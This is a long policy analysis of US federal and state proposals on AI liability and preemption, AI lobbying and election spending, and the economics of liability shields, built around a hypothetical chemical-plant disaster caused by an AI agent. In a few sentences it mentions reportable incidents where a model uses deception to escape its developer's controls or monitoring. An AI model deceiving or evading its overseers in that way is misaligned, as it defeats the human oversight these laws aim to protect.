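On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

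The phrase resembles clause A, and the draft adds a savings clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, that clause would keep general laws, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI in force. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office adds that people could still bring product liability claims. The plant families could therefore sue the developer much as they can now.

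The families would face two new limits. The draft requires large developers to hire licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, and makes those auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. The families could not sue an auditor that had carelessly approved the developer's safety procedures. The draft could also stop state legislatures from changing tort law for AI. A court might decide that a statute making frontier developers strictly liable for how they train models is neither a common-law remedy nor a general law. Bills like those Weil has worked on in New York and Rhode Island could fail for that reason, although judges could still develop the common law case by case.

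The effect on California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, is less clear. A developer could argue that AB 316 singles out AI developers. But it probably doesn't regulate development, because it concerns what a defendant may argue after someone has been hurt.

Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would preempt California's AB 2013 (on summaries of training data) and part of SB 942 (on marking AI-generated content). Roll Call points out that the text does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. In either case, the state could no longer enforce its own version, though its attorney general could enforce the federal one.

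The federal draft would be stronger than the state laws in some ways. Developers could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and the draft also covers incidents in which nobody has yet been hurt. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's list of reportable incidents omits a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, which the state laws include.

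The strongest objections concerned the draft's limits on future state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Some Republicans also objected. Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

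On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform standards for transparency, audits and incident reports in order to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

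### The Senate negotiators' draft

The Senate talks of September 2026 involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan, Reuters based its description of their plan on accounts from aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

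Such a bill could either greatly help the plant families or shield the developer, depending on who can enforce the duty of care. If injured people can sue for a breach, the families would no longer have to persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty, at least if the bill counts their disaster as catastrophic. If only federal officials can enforce it, and the override reaches tort claims, the developer would have a legal duty to prevent the disaster but would not have to compensate anyone for it. A savings clause like the one in the June draft would avoid that result.

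*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported on 9 October that the negotiators still seemed far from a deal. That month Politico reported that Anthropic had shown legislators its own draft bill, which would also preempt some state AI laws. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of extreme harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An agent that only made mistakes with valves would not meet that test.

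### Bills that would make suing easier

American courts have not settled whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Durbin introduced in late September 2025, would classify them as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, people could sue a developer for a defective design where a reasonable alternative was feasible, for a failure to warn, for a broken express promise, or under strict liability. The bill also covers AI components inside larger systems, so the plant's control agent would probably count. Classifying AI systems as products is also meant to prevent developers from using Section 230 as a defence.

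The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. A family hurt in 2025 could benefit if the deadline for suing had not passed. But courts would then judge developers by rules that did not exist when they released their models. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the bill altogether and predicts that it would set back American AI and the economy.

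Hawley joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in sponsoring a narrower bill in autumn 2026. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The sponsors argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The bill would help the plant families only if the agent had broken into a computer system.

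Trahan's CLAIM Act fits their case better. She released it as a draft on 7 October, and Wu says it is meant to clarify a developer's liability when its agents cause harm. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan had co-written the draft that would have preempted state rules for three years. That draft preserved tort claims, so she could consistently support both it and a bill that makes those claims easier to win.

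By early December, three more bills were competing to regulate frontier models, and none of them would displace stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

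Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the plant's agent used an approved model, the developer would cite the approval in its defence. The approval might impress a jury but would not necessarily end the suit. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and the Supreme Court let her keep her damages although federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label. The medical device maker in *Riegel* won because Congress had written an express preemption clause for devices, which it had not done for prescription drugs.

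The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the three, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

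Opening the wrong valve and gassing a town seems a clear example of such an action. If the final text makes a developer liable whether or not it was careless, the families would no longer need to identify a test or safeguard the developer should have used. That would meet Weil's concern about failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent. The sponsors would still have to define "unintended". A developer that had published a 5% error rate might say it expected some errors, and a user who tricked a model into causing harm would have intended the result even though the developer did not. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

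The families in the clinic case would probably gain little from any new federal right to sue. Courts presume a federal statute does not apply to events abroad unless Congress says so, and a developer would argue that the officer, not the model, acted against the people in the clinic.

### Where the proposals stood after the midterms

The second column of the table shows what each proposal would probably do to the plant families' suit against the developer.

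| Proposal | Effect on the plant suit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Survives, but states could not write special liability rules for AI | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 |
| Executive order | None | Issued December 2025 |
| White House framework | Survives, unless a third party's crime caused the leak | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Survives, but not against the auditor | Discussion draft, partly turned into the first FRONTIER Act |
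| Senate negotiators' draft | Depends on the savings clause and on who can enforce the duty | No public text or announced deal |
| AI LEAD Act | Adds a federal product liability claim | Introduced, not enacted |
| CLAIM Act | Makes the suit easier | Draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger state law alone | Proposed, not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Survives, though the developer could cite its approval | Proposed, not enacted |
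| SAFE AI Act | Adds liability for the agent's unintended action | Discussion draft |

Congress had been slow even with less contentious bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

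They will do so under new leadership, since the Democrats won both chambers in November. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard has become possible. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a liability law would need substantial Republican support. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. The outgoing Congress could still pass a preemption bill before January, as some Democrats feared in October.

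### One national rule or a gap

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. Following different state rules also costs money. After the same serious incident, a developer may have 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to Illinois. This is hardest for small companies, and AB 2013 applies to them too. Obernolte and Trahan add in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that rules for such an important technology have to survive changes of government, so both parties need to write them.

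These are good reasons for a single set of reporting rules but weaker reasons to displace tort law, which has always differed between states and has not stopped companies from selling cars and drugs nationwide. Differences between state AI laws are also less of a burden than the number of state bills suggests, because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar.

Critics of preemption worry most that Congress will remove state rules without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium did not create a federal safety standard, and the White House framework opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

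Federal preemption can leave injured people without compensation, as health insurance shows. In 1974 Congress passed an employee benefits law with a broad preemption clause, partly so that employers could run the same plan in every state. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), two patients said they had been injured after their insurers refused to pay for treatment their doctors had recommended. The Supreme Court held that the federal law displaced their claims under a Texas statute. The federal law let them sue for the denied benefits, but not for their injuries.

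A federal safety standard for AI would fill that kind of gap only if injured people could enforce it. Under the June draft, a developer that broke the rules for 100 days could owe the government $100 million, but the families of the 120 dead would receive none of it. Their compensation would depend on the clause preserving common-law remedies.

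## Who lobbies for liability limits, and how

One sentence in a savings clause can determine whether the families in the plant case can sue the developer. A lobbyist can ask a senator's staff to weaken that sentence, and the public may never learn that the meeting concerned liability. AI companies also respond to government consultations, testify at hearings and work through trade associations. Since 2025, some of these companies and their executives and investors have spent heavily on elections.

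### What the federal filings show

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists in Washington report their lobbying spending every quarter. Each filing lists the total spent, the subjects discussed, the lobbyists' names and the parts of government they contacted. The company doesn't have to disclose what position it took or how much it spent on each subject.

| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter | Quarter |
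|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 |
| Google | $3.57 million | April–June 2026 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | April–June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | April–June 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | April–June 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | April–June 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | More than $1 million | July–September 2025 |

Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The figures for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and those for Anthropic and Nvidia come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The figure for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, comes from TipRanks and is a year older than the others.

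POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That increase implies about $6.1 million for April to June, well above the three companies' total of $4.4 million in the table. POGO evidently counts more spending than the other outlets do, so its total can't be used to update the table.

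Readers can't tell from these filings what share of the money went on liability or defence. The tracker Congress.wiki divides each filing's amount evenly among its subjects, so a $1.2 million filing with six subjects counts as $200,000 for each, even if the lobbyists spent almost the whole quarter on one. The subjects also vary widely, with one 2026 filing covering AI in health care, user wellbeing, export controls, the census budget and the Pentagon's acceptable use policy.

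The filings sometimes reveal an interest in defence. Anthropic's report for early 2026 listed Pentagon procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policy, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Neither list mentions liability, but a lobbyist who reports discussing "legislation" may have discussed a bill's liability clause.

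A lobbying filing is more informative when it names a bill, though readers still have to learn from other sources which side the lobbyist took. In 2025, for example, the trade groups for film studios and record companies reported lobbying on the NO FAKES Act (Axios, 2025), which would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorised digital replicas.

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) presents $20 million of lobbying in early 2026 alongside the industry's defeats in court, suggesting that the defeats motivated the spending. The timing is consistent with that, but the total covers 11 technology companies and their trade associations, some of them mainly concerned with social media, and they would have had many reasons to lobby even without the lawsuits.

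### What the companies asked the White House for

Written submissions are much better evidence of what companies want. In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. The 1995 act doesn't count such comments as lobbying contacts, but the government published them.

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily give the federal government access to their models in return for "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained that the states had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and argued that complying with burdensome state laws would help China. The word "including" implies that OpenAI wanted something beyond preemption, but it didn't specify what. Under this proposal, as under the White House framework of 2026, the plant families'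 suit would depend on whether the protection applied to claims for damages.

Google argued that a developer often "has little to no visibility or control" over how others use its model, and so should not be responsible for misuse. It thought deployers could usually understand and manage the risks better. This argument doesn't excuse the developer in the plant case, where nobody misused the agent. It fits classified military work better, since Anthropic, for one, could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

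Andreessen Horowitz asked for federal preemption of state rules on model development and wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI instead. Anthropic asked for none of this in its submission, which focused on government testing of models for national security risks, stricter export controls and more electricity for data centres.

The White House's July 2025 plan did not give developers immunity, but it ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations to make sure they didn't advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation".

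### The fight over SB 1047

The companies had made several of these arguments the year before in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take that care led to a disaster. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, though their lawyers could have cited its duty of care in a negligence case.

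Meta objected that the bill would discourage open models, because a developer can't control what others do with a model that anyone can download. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security and competitiveness.

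Anthropic first asked Wiener to amend the bill by dropping most enforcement before harm occurred and relying on liability afterwards, with courts considering the quality of the developer's safety plan. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In this case Anthropic preferred liability to advance regulation, the opposite of what Lehane said OpenAI wanted in 2026.

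The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter of support, and so did many Hollywood actors. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Industry pressure may have influenced him, but the objection was serious, because a small model that runs a chemical plant could do more damage than a large one used only for low-risk tasks.

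### Testimony and trade associations

Testimony records a company's exact words, but it can still mislead about the company's position. OpenAI testified for the Illinois bill that contained a liability shield, then said it had never endorsed the shield. Companies also change their minds. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

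A trade association can say what a member would rather not say under its own name. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce campaigned against SB 1047. In Washington, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other organisation; Microsoft had 63 (Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*). The Chamber has campaigned for decades to limit civil lawsuits of all kinds and has a separate institute to do so. An association's lobbying report doesn't show which member asked for a position or whether some members disagreed.

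### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. It must disclose its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, was launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Because the Brockmans gave as individuals, their gift doesn't establish OpenAI's position. By April 2026, the network said it had raised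 more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). It has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans. Citation Needed notes that it also has an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections, including one only for California. It pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to the first two, according to Issue One. State legislators write the frontier safety laws and can change tort law, so California legislative elections may affect Meta's liability more than congressional elections do.

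Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while groups opposed to regulation had vast resources (WYSU, 2026). A second gift in July brought the total to $40 million, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

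Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Earle, however, reports that the nonprofit gave $3 million to a committee backing a congressional candidate. Both accounts can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, or if the condition applied to only one of the gifts. Even a strict condition has a limited effect, because using Anthropic's money for policy work frees the group's other money for campaigns.

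### The races and the results

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. His opponents presumably also meant their spending as a warning to other legislators who might sponsor such laws.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
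| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican committee and a pro-data-centre group spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future spent $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First spent $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
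| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Most of these figures come from Sataua. The Colorado figure comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White also gives a lower figure for the AI money in South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.

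Bores's defeat was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network did not celebrate the result, and Nathan Calvin of Encode took its silence as a sign that it knew it was not responsible (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Public First also got little for its $15 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Very little of it went to the races that decided control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general election races had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats and finished with just over $20 million. White thinks such committees give small sums to near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty. If so, we can infer little from the network's losses in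 close races about how much influence it bought. Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Voters weren't deciding about liability either. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which under 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Data centres were the most visible AI issue. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

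### What the advertisements said

None of the advertisements that the press described in detail mentioned liability. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that it didn't explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China". In Kansas, another pro-AI group warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit". Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities, although one of the network's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company.

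Campaigns choose messages that win votes, so the choice is unsurprising. But it means a legislator who won partly because of this money has no mandate from voters to limit lawsuits against AI developers.

### Whether defence work and liability lobbying are connected

Many of the same companies and investors want both military contracts and limits on liability, but there is little public evidence that they pursue the two together.

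Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that would help China (Fortune (2025)), and most of the developers similarly justified their military sales by pointing to authoritarian rivals. But the industry uses the argument about China in nearly every request it makes. OpenAI's submission of March 2025 also used it to defend training models on copyrighted books. Anthropic makes a version of it in favour of military AI and export controls, yet opposed the Illinois shield.

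The developers also have personal ties to the military. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 the Army Reserve made senior executives of OpenAI, Meta and Palantir lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, two months after he left the Pentagon. These appointments help a company sell to the military, but none is evidence of work on liability.

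Investors' interests overlap more directly. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in both OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril, so it would gain from both lighter rules on AI and larger defence budgets. AI and defence companies also share lobbying firms. Bloomberg Government found that Nvidia and Palantir both use Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. That firm also represents Toast, which makes restaurant software, so sharing a lobbying firm is weak evidence of shared interests.

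In late 2025 Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the defence authorisation bill, but gave up when the idea met resistance in both parties. They chose that bill mainly for convenience, because Congress passes one every year and legislators try to attach all sorts of proposals to it.

OpenAI's 2025 submission comes closest to directly linking military contracts with legal protection. OpenAI proposed that developers earn protection from state rules on frontier models by cooperating with the government on national security, which meant letting officials examine their models for dangers. It did not ask for immunity when the armed forces use its model and kill the wrong people, and no frontier developer has publicly asked Congress for that. A developer might not need to, because it could ask the Pentagon for an indemnity in a contract that the public can't read.

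The order of events also counts against a strong connection. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI and Google won their Pentagon contracts for frontier models, and while Google still had its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Their reasons for opposing the bill came from their civilian business and would apply even if the Pentagon bought nothing from them.

### The companies' reasons and their opponents

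OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz argue for a national standard on the usual grounds that state laws are a patchwork and burden start-ups. Developers also have information about their models that legislators need, and a company that never lobbied would leave lobbying on the subject to its rivals.

Critics suspect Anthropic of self-interest too. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". This suspicion is reasonable for rules that cost every developer the same amount, since a large company can afford them more easily. It is less reasonable for liability, because the developer with the most customers has the most to lose from lawsuits.

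Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but in Manhattan Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one. The claim is closer to the truth in Washington, where the Chamber of Commerce and the largest technology companies have far more lobbyists than the safety groups do. Public First, the best-funded group on the safety side, depends heavily on Anthropic, so it can't easily claim to be independent of the industry.

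Consumer and civil rights groups have relied more on joint action by many organisations than on money. In May 2025 Demand Progress, a progressive group, organised a letter from more than 100 organisations against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it, and the Senate then rejected it almost unanimously. In 2026 Demand Progress set up a website to track Leading the Future's spending, according to Common Dreams.

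Trial lawyers have the most direct interest in preserving the right to sue. Their association, the American Association for Justice, has long lobbied against federal limits on state tort claims. Its members usually take a share of the damages, often about a third, so a shield for developers would cost them fees and deprive their clients of compensation. Their interests are closely aligned with those of the plant's families on this question, but not every group that wants stricter regulation shares that alignment. Anthropic backed Public First Action because it opposes federal attempts to block state laws without adequate safeguards, and a legislature could satisfy that demand with audits and penalties that pay the families nothing.

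## What shields do to safety and accountability

The threat of damages motivates a developer to be careful only up to the amount it could lose. A liability shield removes that threat, so how much it reduces safety depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the developer's wealth.

### A disaster larger than the developer

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody has reliable ones.) The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so a developer that considers only its own money won't buy it.

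*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the general case of a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a company with assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes too little care. It also takes on too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it has only $100 million to lose. Such companies also have little reason to insure. Someone with $30,000 who bought full cover against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

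Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the precaution cost $4 million and courts required it, the developer would buy it under negligence to avoid the whole $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would save only $2.5 million, so it would not buy the precaution. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, ranks the two rules the opposite way under different assumptions about the cost of care.

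The table returns to the precaution that costs $20 million. It assumes that insurance premiums equal expected payouts.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost per year | Saving from the precaution | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, no insurance | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Negligence, if courts require the precaution | $5 million | $5 million | No |
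| Compulsory insurance for $1 trillion, cheaper for careful developers | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for $1 trillion, same price for all | $100 million | $0 | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion, cheaper for careful developers | $6 million | $3 million | No |

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem or make it worse, depending on whether the insurer can tell which developers are careful. If it can't, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) adds that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Nobody sells $1 trillion of cover. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer's assets and insurance together exceeded $400 billion.

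Some real developers may pass that threshold. A sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. Much of such a company's value is expected future profit. Most of that value would disappear after a disaster, so it could not compensate the victims, but the owners would still lose it. Liability may therefore deter the largest developers more than the usual example suggests, and their smaller rivals much less.

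The developer in the example skips the $20 million precaution with or without immunity, but full immunity would remove its reason to buy precautions that cost less than $2.5 million. For harm the developer can pay for in full, such as the 120 deaths in the plant case at $600 million, immunity removes all the financial incentive that damages provide.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk before such a disaster happens, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal it.

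Suppose the fault that could cause the trillion-dollar disaster also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. The developer already faces $5 million of the disaster's $100 million in expected annual harm, which leaves $95 million a year that it would never pay. To recover that sum from an accident expected once in 100 years, a court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages on top of the $100 million in compensation. The developer could pay this. Its expected cost would rise to $101 million a year, equal to the total expected harm from both risks. If the precaution halves both risks, it would then save the developer $50.5 million a year, so the developer would buy it.

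The proposal depends on the same precautions preventing both small accidents and catastrophes. A $10 million filter that stopped every small accident but did not reduce the risk of catastrophe would save the developer $96 million a year in expected damages but save society only $1 million. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that developers might eliminate warning shots in this way. He answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that liability handles catastrophic risks badly if there is unlikely to be any warning.

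Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If they put it ten times too high, the award would be about $95 billion and would bankrupt the developer. Existing law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the example is 95 times the compensation. Weil wants legislators to loosen such limits and to remove the need to prove negligence.

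He also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted his talk in February. The two aims partly conflict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that legislators could make AI liability easier to insure by limiting or barring punitive damages.

### When liability drives away useful products

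Liability can also discourage developers from selling products that benefit the public. Suppose a diagnostic model brings patients $500 million of benefits a year, earns its developer $20 million and causes $30 million of injuries. If the developer had to pay for all the injuries, it would lose money. It could raise the price, but a supplier that earns little from a risky use may find it simpler to stop selling for that use.

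Lawsuits over medical implants drove away companies that supplied the materials. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. Many failed, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents on each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but they were expensive, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that the number of implant patents then fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own polymer patents did not fall noticeably. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if their materials met the buyer's specifications, but left the implant makers liable.

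A developer that sells general access to a model is in a similar position, because it may earn little from a hospital that could expose it to a large lawsuit. The comparison fits the plant case badly, because DuPont sold a passive material and left the design to others, while the plant's developer built an agent that operates machinery and marketed it for that work. Patent counts also don't measure the value of inventions, so some of the lost implants may have been bad ones.

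Small aircraft provide the best evidence that a shield can improve safety. Annual US sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while manufacturers faced suits over planes they had built decades earlier. A 1994 law barred suits against manufacturers over most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. Because the planes were already built, redesign could hardly explain any change. A later version, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), found that losing the right to sue was associated with a drop of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Modest changes in how much and how people flew explained most of the drop.

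A chemical company might similarly install more safeguards if it could not pass some of the blame to a developer. But a pilot can prevent a crash and may die in it, while the people in the town have no control over the agent. The manufacturers also stayed liable for each plane's first 18 years, so they still had a reason to design it well. A frontier model is usually obsolete within a few years, so a shield that began at release would cover its whole useful life.

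### Shields with and without a fund

| Shield | What it does | Who pays injured people | Federal safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Caps liability for a nuclear accident | Insurers, then all reactor operators | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Childhood vaccine law, 1986 | Sends claims to a no-fault programme first | A fund from a tax on vaccines | Food and Drug Administration |
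| Small aircraft law, 1994 | Ends most suits after 18 years | Other defendants, such as owners or pilots | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Implant materials law, 1998 | Protects suppliers of materials | Implant makers | Food and Drug Administration |
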